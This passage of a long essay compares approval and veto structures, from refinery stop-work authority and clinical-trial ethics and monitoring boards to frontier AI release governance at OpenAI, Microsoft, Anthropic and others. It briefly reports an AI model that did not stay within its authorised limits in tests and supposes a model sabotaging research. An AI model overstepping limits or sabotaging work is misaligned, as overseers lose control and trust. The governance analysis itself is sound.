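Workers with the authority to stop work may not use it when stopping would cost the most. In March 2010, 46% of crew members surveyed on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Weeks later, an explosion on the rig killed 11 people. In 2012, workers at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, tried to deal with a leaking pipe while the plant kept running. The pipe burst, and about 15,000 local people sought medical treatment. The US Chemical Safety Board found that employees had been reluctant to use their stop-work authority.

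Toyota workers pull the cord many times a week to ask for help with small problems. A refinery worker who calls for a shutdown contradicts his managers at great expense, perhaps for the first time in his career. Airlines' go-around rule falls between these two cases, and crews rarely use it. Records of formal stops may understate how often people act, because workers can also change how they do a risky job without halting it.

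### Ways out of a deadlock

Organisations that want to avoid endless disagreement can adopt a rule for breaking it. Each rule makes one kind of error more likely.

| Rule | What happens if keyholders stay divided | Error it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit, silence means yes | The action goes ahead unless someone objects in time | False approval |
| Time limit, silence means no | The proposal lapses | Wrongful refusal |
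| Escalation | A superior decides | Whichever error the superior fears less |
| Casting vote | The chair decides | Depends on the chair, or on a convention that binds the chair |
| Override with published reasons | One person may go ahead but must explain why in public | False approval |
| Emergency exception | One person may act without the others | False approval if it covers starting, wrongful refusal if it covers stopping |

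When a keyholder misses a deadline, the rules can treat silence as approval or refusal. If an American president neither signs nor vetoes a bill within ten days, not counting Sundays, it becomes law if Congress is in session but usually fails if Congress has adjourned. Suppose the second reviewer in the 1,000-proposal company is too busy to answer on a quarter of the proposals. The company approves 8 unsafe proposals and blocks 151 safe ones if silence counts as approval, but approves 3 unsafe proposals and blocks 353 safe ones if silence counts as refusal.

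Escalation brings in someone with a wider view, but a chief executive who wants a launch will usually decide in favour of launching. Escalation also works only if disagreements reach the superior. If UN rules had required every refused request for air support to go to Janvier, he would have known about the attack on Srebrenica three days earlier.

A casting vote is less arbitrary if the chair follows a rule set in advance. By convention, the Speaker of the British House of Commons breaks a tie in favour of further debate or, failing that, of leaving things as they are. In April 2019, members split 310 to 310 on a proposal for more time to debate Brexit options, and Speaker John Bercow voted against it on the principle that only a majority should make such a decision.

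British ministers can override their most senior civil servants on spending, but only in writing. A civil servant who thinks a payment is poor value for public money can ask for a formal direction, which the government normally publishes. In 2015 ministers directed officials to pay £3 million to the charity Kids Company despite such an objection, and the charity closed within days of receiving the money. The requirement for a written direction did not prevent the mistake, but the published record made clear that ministers were responsible. The threat of publication may have stopped other proposed payments that the public never heard about.

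Emergency exceptions tend to outlast the emergency, as the forgotten permission behind the Ronin theft did. An exception that expires on a fixed date, unless all the keyholders renew it, avoids this problem.

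## Outside boards that can stop medical research

Most large medical trials answer to two outside bodies. An ethics review board, which Americans call an institutional review board, must approve the plan before the study starts, since a careful reader can see in advance whether it is unethical. Only the results can show whether the treatment harms people, so a data safety monitoring board reviews them during the trial and recommends continuing, changing or stopping it.

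### A veto and a recommendation

Under the federal rules in Cal State East Bay's *Criteria for Approval or Suspension of Research*, university officials may refuse research that the ethics board has approved, but they may not allow research without its approval. The board can also suspend a study that breaks its requirements or causes unexpected serious harm. The 2024 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for research on people, calls for ethics committees everywhere to have this power.

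The monitoring board only advises. The trial's sponsor, the company or agency responsible for it, sets up the board and receives its recommendations, according to *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator. The FDA strongly recommends a board when participants risk death or serious illness, but requires one only for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent.

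| | Ethics review board | Monitoring board |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Before the study, then at intervals | During the trial |
| What it sees | The plan, the consent form and reports of harm | Results for each treatment group |
| Who appoints it | A university or hospital, or a commercial firm that sponsors hire | Usually the sponsor |
| Who pays | The institution, or the sponsor through fees | Usually the sponsor |
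| Effect of a "no" | The study cannot start, or must stop | The sponsor decides what to do |

Both bodies therefore have some ties to the people they check, of the kind that weaken risk officers in banks. The monitoring board's advice still carries great weight, because a sponsor who ignored a warning would have to defend that decision to the ethics board, the regulator and perhaps a court. Neither body can force a sponsor to continue a trial. In 2000 a drug company ended CONVINCE, a blood-pressure trial with about 16,600 patients, two years early for commercial reasons.

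### Inside a monitoring board

In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug. The FDA notes that the monitoring board is often the only group that sees unblinded results, which show how each treatment group is doing. Someone has to see them because many of the harms a drug can cause also occur without it. A doctor cannot tell whether the drug caused one elderly patient's heart attack, but the board can detect the harm if the group taking the drug has twice as many heart attacks as the other.

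The sponsor and the board agree at the outset on a charter that sets out how the board works. Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* lists the usual contents, such as membership, the frequency of meetings, the quorum and the recommendations the board may make. Meetings typically have an open and a closed session. In the open session, the sponsor's staff discuss matters such as recruitment without seeing results by group. In the closed session, only the board and an independent statistician see the unblinded results.

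Afterwards the board normally tells the sponsor its recommendation and nothing about the results. If doctors heard that the drug was doing better than the placebo, they might refuse to let patients risk getting the placebo, and the sponsor might alter the trial to suit the results. Cytel's *Regulatory Guidance on Patient-Centric DMC Risk-Benefit Assessments* points out that many boards receive data on a drug's benefits only if they ask, and that by asking they reveal to the sponsor that they are worried about its safety. The FDA's draft avoids this problem by recommending that boards have access to both benefit and safety data.

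### Why repeated looks need stricter thresholds

Suppose a heart drug does nothing. A trial with two equal groups will run until 400 patients have died, and the board looks at the results after every 100 deaths. Each death is equally likely to fall in either group. At the end, chance alone would produce a gap of 40 deaths or more (220 against 180) about 5% of the time, which is the usual standard of proof. But if the board applied the 5% standard at each of its four looks, any one of them could show a large enough gap by chance, and the board would wrongly find a difference about 13% of the time.

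A stopping boundary is a threshold, fixed in advance, that the results must cross before the board considers stopping. To set one, statisticians divide the gap between the groups by the square root of the number of deaths. The result, z, is beyond 1.96 in either direction 5% of the time if the drug does nothing. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 that at look k out of K, z should have to reach

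C × √(K/k),

where C is chosen to keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5%. For four looks, C is about 2.02. After 100k deaths, the gap must therefore be at least 2.02 × √(4/k) × √(100k), or about 40.5. The k cancels out, so the board needs the same gap at every look. Since the total number of deaths is even at each look, the smallest gap that qualifies is 42.

| Deaths so far | Smallest split that passes an ordinary 5% test | Smallest split that passes O'Brien–Fleming | O'Brien–Fleming p-value |
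|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60–40 | 71–29 | 0.0001 |
| 200 | 114–86 | 121–79 | 0.004 |
| 300 | 167–133 | 171–129 | 0.019 |
| 400 | 220–180 | 221–179 | 0.043 |

The p-values, from BCcampus' *Truncated studies*, are the chances of seeing a gap that large at each check if the drug did nothing. The early thresholds are very strict, but the last is almost the same as in a trial with no early checks, so the board loses little by checking early.

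Many boards make the boundary for stopping a trial easier to cross for harm than for benefit, since nobody needs to know exactly how dangerous a drug is before they stop giving it to people. Boundaries are only guides, so a board may recommend continuing past one to learn about side effects, or stopping before reaching one because of several worrying results, none of which would be enough alone.

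### Three monitoring boards

After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats that are associated with sudden death. In the 1980s doctors widely prescribed drugs to suppress these beats, reasonably assuming that this would save lives. The American government paid for the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested that assumption. In April 1989 the trial's monitoring board recommended stopping two of the three drugs, and the government agency in charge stopped them. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

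No doctor treating a few of these patients could have noticed this, because heart attack survivors often die of heart problems. The gap of 37 deaths would have fallen just short of the boundary in the table, which shows why a board should act on weaker evidence of harm than it would require for a benefit.

The Women's Health Initiative was harder to judge because the treatment had both good and bad effects. One part of the study gave 16,608 women past the menopause either oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. In 2000 and 2001 the monitoring board had the researchers tell participants about early signs of an increase in heart attacks, strokes and blood clots. In May 2002 it recommended stopping this part of the study after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5. The number of breast cancers had crossed the boundary for harm, and an index that combined the main outcomes suggested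 more harm than good. For every 10,000 women treated for a year, there were about 8 more breast cancers, 7 more coronary events, 8 more strokes and 8 more clots in the lungs, but 6 fewer bowel cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures.

The government followed that recommendation. Two years later, the board could not agree on whether to stop another part of the study, which tested oestrogen alone, and the National Institutes of Health ended it anyway, showing that the government had the power to decide. Doctors still argue about how far the 2002 results apply to women who start hormones around the age of 50, since the participants were 63 on average. That dispute is mostly about what doctors concluded from the trial, while the board's duty was to the women in it.

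On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced in a press release that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective. That night the board overseeing the trial told the company and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases that the figures might be out of date, and the institute made the concern public within hours. ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021) cites a letter, obtained by the New York Times, in which the board put the figure at 69–74%. According to CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data*, AstraZeneca replied that it had used a planned interim analysis with data up to 17 February, and promised fuller results within 48 hours. The fuller results put efficacy at 76%.

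The board could not have blocked the announcement. It had influence because the National Institutes of Health had convened it, so it reported to a government agency that was willing to speak publicly. A company-appointed board would ordinarily have written only to the company. Speaking out also had a drawback. Anthony Fauci, director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, said that this was "very likely a very good vaccine" and that the episode might add to people's hesitancy.

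### Do trials that stop early exaggerate?

In the example with 400 deaths, the trial can stop for benefit at the first look only if the drug appears to prevent at least 59% of deaths. If the drug really prevents 20%, the trial can stop then only by luck, and doctors will read that the drug works about three times as well as it does.

*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) looked for this exaggeration by comparing 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials on the same 63 questions that had not. Relative risk is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the comparison group, so a lower figure means a better treatment. On average, the relative risk in the trials that stopped early was 0.71 times that in the others. If the other trials found a relative risk of 0.8, a 20% reduction, the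 trials that stopped early would typically find about 0.57, a 43% reduction. The differences were largest in trials with fewer than 500 outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. For 39 of the 63 questions, the other trials together showed no significant benefit.

Scott Berry, Bradley Carlin and Jason Connor objected that the comparison was circular. Trials stop early because their results are good, so sorting trials by whether they stopped is like sorting patients by whether they recovered. Other statisticians argued that an average over all the trials, including those that stopped, would be almost unbiased. Bassler and colleagues replied that the ratio was still 0.85 when they compared the trials that stopped early with all the trials. The true figure probably depends on which trials get published, but both sides accept that the estimate from a trial that stopped early tends to be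 too high.

Simulations avoid the dispute because the researcher knows the true effect. *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early* (Liu and Garrison, 2022) simulated a million trials, each with one interim analysis halfway through and an O'Brien–Fleming threshold for stopping. In the trials that stopped, the true reduction in risk was about two-thirds of the observed one, but the treatment was harmful in fewer than 1% of them. In simulations of a much larger trial, the exaggeration was only about 2 percentage points. The results depend on a panel's guesses about how often new drugs work, and the exaggeration was worse when the researchers assumed that fewer do.

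Stopping a trial early for benefit is therefore much more likely to mislead doctors about how well a treatment works than about whether it works. This matters most when the treatment has serious side effects or a good alternative exists. It matters less when people are dying and the new treatment is clearly keeping them alive, because continuing the trial would mean giving some patients the worse treatment for a more precise estimate. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, part of the international guideline on reporting trials, recommends that researchers state why a trial stopped, who decided and what part the funder played.

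### The same study before 43 ethics boards

Ethics boards often disagree about the same proposal. In a 2006 paper, Lee Green and colleagues described submitting one low-risk study of medical practice to boards at 43 sites of the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for American veterans. One board exempted the study from review, 10 gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286, and the process took about 4,680 hours of staff time. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

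Disagreement between boards would be useful if some noticed dangers that others missed. But when 43 boards review one study, each can block it only at its own site. If each board independently approved a fifth of unsafe studies, an unsafe study would go ahead at about nine of the 43 sites. The boards that refused it would protect their own patients, but might never tell the other boards why.

### A device that did not exist

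A sponsor that needs approval for only one site may be able to choose the board. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony to Congress, describes a test of this system by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. The office invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery, then sent the plan to three commercial ethics boards. One board approved it by seven votes to none, calling the device "probably very safe". That board had accepted, without checking, a false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device. A member of another board called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

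The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* identifies Coast IRB as the approving board and reports that the fake device was modeled on a real product that the FDA had taken off the market. Coast closed soon afterwards, with about 300 active trials to transfer, according to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*. The investigators also set up a fake ethics board that advertised "Fast Approval!", and a real company sent it a study involving invasive surgery.

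The investigators picked the three boards for their light paperwork, so the results cannot establish how common such failures are. But a sponsor who can go from board to board needs only one careless board. If each board independently approves a fifth of unsafe studies, a sponsor who tries three will get at least one approval about half the time. In 2002 the FDA considered making sponsors disclose earlier reviews to each new board, but it dropped the idea in 2006. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that commercial boards handled 48% of reviews of research on investigational drugs in 2021, up from 25% in 2012.

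### One board for many sites

Since 2020, most federally funded studies that run at several American sites have had to use a single ethics board. Under eCFR's *Cooperative Research*, the funding agency identifies the board, which makes it harder for a researcher to shop for a lenient one. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) proposed a similar requirement for the trials the agency regulates. In CustomsMobile's *Cooperative research*, a copy of the regulations checked in February 2026, those trials are still allowed but not required to share a review.

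A single board makes the same number of mistakes on average as separate boards, but its mistakes affect every site at once. In the example of 43 sites, it would approve an unsafe study at every site a fifth of the time and at no site the rest of the time. It also ends duplicate reviews. Todd Wagner and colleagues studied the National Cancer Institute's central board in 2010 and found that sites using it got approval about 34 days sooner and spent about six fewer hours of research staff's time. The board still cost about $55,000 a month more than it saved, because too few sites had joined. The FDA expects its own proposal to reduce administrative costs.

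The saving in time is real but modest, and these results do not show whether participants are more or less safe. Research on ethics boards in general has the same gap. In 2011 Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 studies of American boards and found plenty of evidence that their decisions varied, but little about whether they protected participants.

### Does review cost more lives than it saves?

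When a trial is delayed, people may die without knowing that its results could have saved them. The physician Simon Whitney gives the example of ISIS-2, a trial of more than 17,000 heart attack patients in the 1980s. It found that aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug together cut deaths from heart and blood vessel disease over five weeks from 13.2% to 8.0%. Whitney argues that American requirements for long consent forms slowed recruitment by about six months and caused thousands of deaths.

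Ethics review has also interrupted research that carried hardly any risk. Intensive care units in Michigan used a checklist to reduce bloodstream infections from catheters by about two-thirds. In 2007 federal officials ruled that the project had needed fuller ethics review, and data collection stopped until they changed their minds a few months later.

If review delayed every trial by six months, and one trial in ten found a treatment that saved 1,000 lives a year, the delay would cause an average of 50 deaths per trial. Few trials are dangerous enough for an ethics board to prevent 50 deaths among the participants, so review would do more harm than good. But this estimate favors critics of review, because sponsors can often prepare other parts of a trial while they wait, so a six-month review need not delay a treatment by six months. Review can also be fast. In March 2020 the British RECOVERY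 trial of Covid-19 treatments enrolled its first patient nine days after researchers drafted the plan.

The case for outside review rests on what researchers did without it. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis in Alabama and withheld treatment, even after penicillin had become the standard cure. In 1969 a panel made up almost entirely of doctors considered whether to end the study, and only one member objected to continuing. The study ended three years later, after newspapers reported on it, and in 1974 Congress passed the law that led to today's ethics boards. Federal rules now require each board to include at least one member who is not a scientist and one from outside the institution. These rules address the shared outlook that kept the 1969 panel from stopping the study, but they do not guarantee that a board is competent. Kutz describes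 a man who died in a Texas drug trial in 2002 after a board failed to make sure participants knew the risks.

The strongest complaints concern low-risk studies and duplicate reviews, while the abuses involved serious harm to people who had not consented. An ethics board's veto is therefore easiest to defend for research that could injure someone, and regulators have been loosening the requirements for low-risk research. The 2018 American rules exempted more low-risk research and ended most yearly reviews of minimal-risk studies. Since 2024 the FDA has let boards waive consent for some minimal-risk trials.

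European regulators have kept the veto but set a deadline for using it. Since January 2025, all drug trials in the European Union have come under a regulation that lets sponsors apply to several countries with one application, while one country leads the scientific assessment. If an ethics committee refuses a trial, its own country must still refuse it. But if a country misses its deadline, the lead country's conclusion becomes its decision, so a slow reviewer can no longer block a trial by not responding. In April 2026, Britain wrote into law a combined review by its drug regulator and an ethics committee.

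## Who must agree before a frontier AI model is released

American law usually requires a hospital to get an ethics board's approval before running a drug trial, but AI companies write their own rules about who must approve a new model. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish such rules and follow them, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation, but each company still decides who signs. The clearest case of one company needing another's approval to release a model is an arrangement between OpenAI and Microsoft that began in 2021.

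### The joint board of OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019, supplied the computers that trained its models and built those models into its own products. In a statement for a British government summit on AI safety, Microsoft (2023) described a Deployment Safety Board it ran jointly with OpenAI. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or its use in a later product. Staff prepared a file showing how they had identified, measured and reduced risks. According to Microsoft, the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

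Microsoft then ran its own review of the finished product, because a product can include safeguards that the bare model lacks. A GPT-4 feature in Bing, Microsoft's search engine, should therefore have passed both the joint review and Microsoft's internal one.

Neither company could dismiss the other's reviewers or set their pay, so the joint board avoided most of the pressure that a superior can put on a keyholder. Each company could catch a danger the other had missed, but both stood to earn money from a release, so neither had much reason to resist a launch that both wanted. Microsoft did not say how many members had to approve a model, or what happened if the two companies disagreed.

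### GPT-4 in India

In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot behaved strangely with American users. The company told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India since late 2020. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* traced similar problems to public tests in November 2022.

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India in 2022, months before its release, without waiting for the joint board's approval. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that Bing had run a small test with an early version of the model. Shaw said the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it afterwards.

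An investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in The New Yorker, covered in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), gave more detail. According to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, the investigation found that OpenAI had advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which chief executive Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, described the incident as "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam also reports that nobody told OpenAI's leaders about the test at the time, so Altman may not have mentioned it because he did not know.

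Microsoft already had a working copy of GPT-4, and nothing in its systems required the joint board's consent before Bing could use it. The requirement for the board's consent therefore rested on an understanding, as Britain's did for American cruise missiles, rather than on a lock like the keys to the Thor missiles.

The later approval was also a much weaker check than approval before the test would have been. Refusing could no longer protect the people who had already used the chatbot, and it would have embarrassed Microsoft.

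### Disputes over what the board had approved

The second problem was that people at OpenAI disagreed about what the joint board had approved. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* repeats The New Yorker's claim that Altman told the directors in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features. The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2025 that Altman claimed approval for three additions to GPT-4, but the joint board had approved one.

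A year later, the question was whether a model needed the safety board's approval at all. In a sworn deposition played in court in May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, an article on the technology site Futurism). Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was GPT-4 Turbo and that Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who had not said this.

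GPT-4 Turbo arguably did not need a review, because it was a cheaper and improved version of a model that the board had already examined, and the companies had agreed to review only models that crossed certain thresholds. But somebody had to decide whether it crossed one. If the person who wants the release can decide that the rule does not apply, the release can go ahead without the second approver's agreement.

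These accounts come largely from people who had clashed with Altman, and Murati now runs a competing company. Her evidence carries some weight because she gave it under oath and because the lawyer's answer, if the Journal has it right, supports her. She also backed Altman's return when the directors dismissed him in 2023, so she was not simply his opponent. The court did not have to settle the matter because the case was about Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI had improperly abandoned its charitable purpose, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*.

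OpenAI has relied on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded in 2024 that the directors had dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety. That conclusion is compatible with Toner's account, because a director who is told about an approval and then learns that it does not exist may lose trust in the chief executive even if the product is safe.

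### OpenAI's current rules

OpenAI's internal process requires approval from one person, the chief executive or his delegate. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leaders choose from the company's employees, only advises that person. Under the first version of the company's framework, published in December 2023, the group could not "filibuster" because leaders could decide without it.

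An advisory group can do little if the company sets the launch date before safety testing is finished. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date. One employee told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

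OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can overrule the chief executive, Sam Altman. The company created the committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left in September 2024, when the company gave the committee the power to delay a release.

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's plan to reorganise its business. Their conditions gave the foundation's committee its present power to halt a release or order other safety measures. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, is not on the operating company's board, but he may attend its meetings and see the safety information it receives.

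OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cannot dismiss the committee's members or tell them how to decide. But he sat on the foundation's board when the agreement took effect, and three of the committee's four members were also directors of the operating company. The committee also depends on OpenAI's staff for most of what it knows about a model.

Because a release goes ahead unless the committee objects, the protection depends on how many releases the committee examines closely. In the company with 1,000 proposals, suppose the chief executive alone would approve 20 unsafe ones. A committee that had to approve every release, and that judged independently but as well as he did, would stop 16 of them. If it examined only a quarter of the releases and let the rest through, it would stop 4. It would also block only 20 of the safe proposals he had approved, instead of 81, which is an advantage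 if the committee examines the most worrying quarter. It can choose that quarter well only if the company tells it which releases are worrying.

OpenAI announced in August 2026, according to Axios, that it would rewrite its safety rules, so this division of power may change.

### Anthropic's two signers

Anthropic's process normally has two signers, but the report they sign may cover many models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect in July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses the dangers of Anthropic's models and explains whether the benefits justify them. Internal experts draft it and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and make "the ultimate determination" about any deployment plans that follow.

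The policy has no rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the officer. The natural reading is that both must approve, which gives the officer a veto. But the policy also does not specify who can appoint or remove the officer, and the veto is much weaker if the chief executive can replace him. In 2024 the post passed from one Anthropic founder, Sam McCandlish, to another, Jared Kaplan. A founder depends less on the chief executive's goodwill than an ordinary employee does, although his shares give him similar financial reasons to favour a release.

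A company that released a model every six weeks would release two to four models between Risk Reports. Anthropic promises a separate public analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. The policy does not repeat the two-signature procedure for that analysis. The officer's duties include approving relevant deployment decisions, so he presumably has a say in each such release, but the policy describes these decisions in less detail than the periodic report.

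The rules for internal use are looser. Risk Reports cover an internal model only if its risks from misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or from automated research could significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. Any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research counts. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of identifying such a model, and the next Risk Report must consider whether the decision to use it was reasonable. This resembles the FDIC's detective controls, which suit losses an organisation can absorb. If a model sabotaged research while the company was preparing its analysis, the report might come too late.

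### When Anthropic needs its board and Trust

Anthropic's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the Risk Report if marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. Marginal risk analysis is Anthropic's term for the argument that releasing a model adds relatively little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic.

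Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic gave up that commitment because it feared that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may be right, but any company that wants to release a risky model can make the same argument. It makes sense to require extra approvals before a company acts on this argument, because competition gives the chief executive a motive to believe it.

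The two extra approvals are not fully independent, because the Trust can choose a majority of the directors, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is also a director. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Still, the trustees do not gain financially from a release, so they are the signers most likely to refuse one that everyone else wants.

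The bigger weakness is in deciding when the extra approvals are required. If Anthropic justifies going ahead even "partly" by marginal risk, it must describe its competitors in the report, but it needs the extra approvals only if that argument plays a major role. The policy does not specify who judges whether the role is major. If the chief executive and the officer make that judgment when they approve the report, they decide whether anyone else must approve it. The same difficulty arose with GPT-4 Turbo.

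Several other provisions make this harder to abuse. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted final report, and they could object if it misdescribed the argument's role. The board and the Trust also receive the internal feedback along with the report, so a disagreement among the experts should reach them, unlike the engineers' objections to the Challenger launch, which did not reach NASA's senior managers. They ordinarily receive both after the decision, though. Anthropic's change log (2026) shows that in April the Trust gained the right to request outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers can publish criticism but cannot stop a release.

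### The other developers

The frameworks that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta published in 2025 leave the release decision to company management. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels cannot be generally released until a council of Google employees accepts a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. The September 2025 version extended this review to large-scale internal use at some of those levels.

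Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework gives the final decision to executive officers or their delegates. Staff send them a recommendation and make the case that the remaining risk is low or medium and that the benefits outweigh it. Microsoft published the framework in February 2025 for its own decisions, and it does not add an outside signer to take the place of the second company on the joint board.

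Under Meta's framework, from the same month, a leadership team can approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so the directors could not oppose him for long. Meta's outside directors are in a weaker position than those at a company whose board can dismiss the chief executive.

xAI, Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX, published a framework in August 2025 that assigns "risk owners" to deal with particular dangers. It describes tests and safeguards in some detail but does not set out a formal chain of approval for a release.

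Microsoft, Google and xAI have also agreed to let American and British government bodies test their models before deployment, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, but agreeing to a test does not give the tester the power to block a release.

| Rules | Who recommends | Who signs | Who else can block | Do the signers share a superior? | If they disagree | Internal use covered? |
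|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft's joint board, 2021 | Staff of both companies | The joint board | Nobody named | No, but both companies profit | Not public | Not public |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | The foundation's safety committee | One signer | The chief executive decides, and the release proceeds unless the committee stops it | Yes |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | The officer is an employee, and the chief executive is the other signer | No rule | Some models |
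| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Staff who prepare the safety case | A company council | Nobody outside management named | Yes | No general release until the council accepts the case | Large-scale use, at some capability levels |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or delegates | Nobody outside management named | Yes | The executives decide | Mainly concerns release |
| Meta, 2025 | Research, product and review teams | A leadership team | Nobody outside management named | Yes | The leadership team decides | Mainly concerns release |
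| xAI, 2025 | Risk owners | No approver named | Nobody named | Yes | No rule | No separate approval |

A company can be more careful than its rules require. Executives who don't need a second person's approval may still refuse to release a model if a colleague they trust objects. But where two people must sign, they may approve a launch without much thought if both want it. The table shows who could stop a release against the chief executive's wishes. Only OpenAI and Anthropic name such a body, and Anthropic requires its board and Trust to sign only in some cases.

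### Who withheld GPT-6.1 Astra?

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Tom Duff Gordon, a policy executive at the company, explained the decision to a British parliamentary committee: "We found it didn't refuse enough, it hadn't progressed enough with alignment" (LBC, *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*). He offered the decision as evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously.

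OpenAI has not said publicly who "we" were. The staff may have seen the test results and never proposed a release, or the chief executive may have accepted the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The Safety and Security Committee may also have halted the release or told him it would. Outsiders could not tell which of these happened.

The decision shows that OpenAI's process can end in a refusal that costs the company money. It doesn't show that requiring a second approval works, because a chief executive who decides alone can also refuse. If Altman made the decision, he can decide differently about the next model when a competitor is about to release something better, whereas if the committee made it, he would have to persuade the committee.

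### Vetoes on the record

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a committee at any of these companies has blocked a release that its chief executive wanted. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that his committee could ask for delays until the company had added safeguards, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee may never have used the power, it may have used it privately, or the company may have changed its plans because it expected an objection.

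On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. This is the best-known attempt by a board to overrule an AI company's chief executive, though it was not about a particular release. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many for jobs Microsoft had offered. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. Helen Toner, one of the three, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

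On paper, OpenAI's directors had more power over Altman than the safety committee has, since they could dismiss him. They could not use that power successfully because the employees and the main investor sided with him. They had also struggled to get information in time to use any smaller power. The committee's right to halt one release is more practical because using it does not force everyone to choose between the board and the chief executive.

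A release committee still depends on employees being willing to report problems. In October 2026 OpenAI defended its dismissal of several safety researchers for an alleged breach of trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The researchers claimed that their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. The company may have had good grounds for dismissing them, but a committee that relies on employees for warnings has reason to ask whether the remaining staff are now less willing to give them.

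OpenAI could show that the committee's power is real, without revealing anything about its models, by publishing each year how many releases the committee examined, how many it delayed or placed conditions on, and whether the chief executive had wanted to proceed. The British government already does something similar when it publishes the written directions ministers use to overrule their officials on spending.

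## Should someone outside the company hold a key to release

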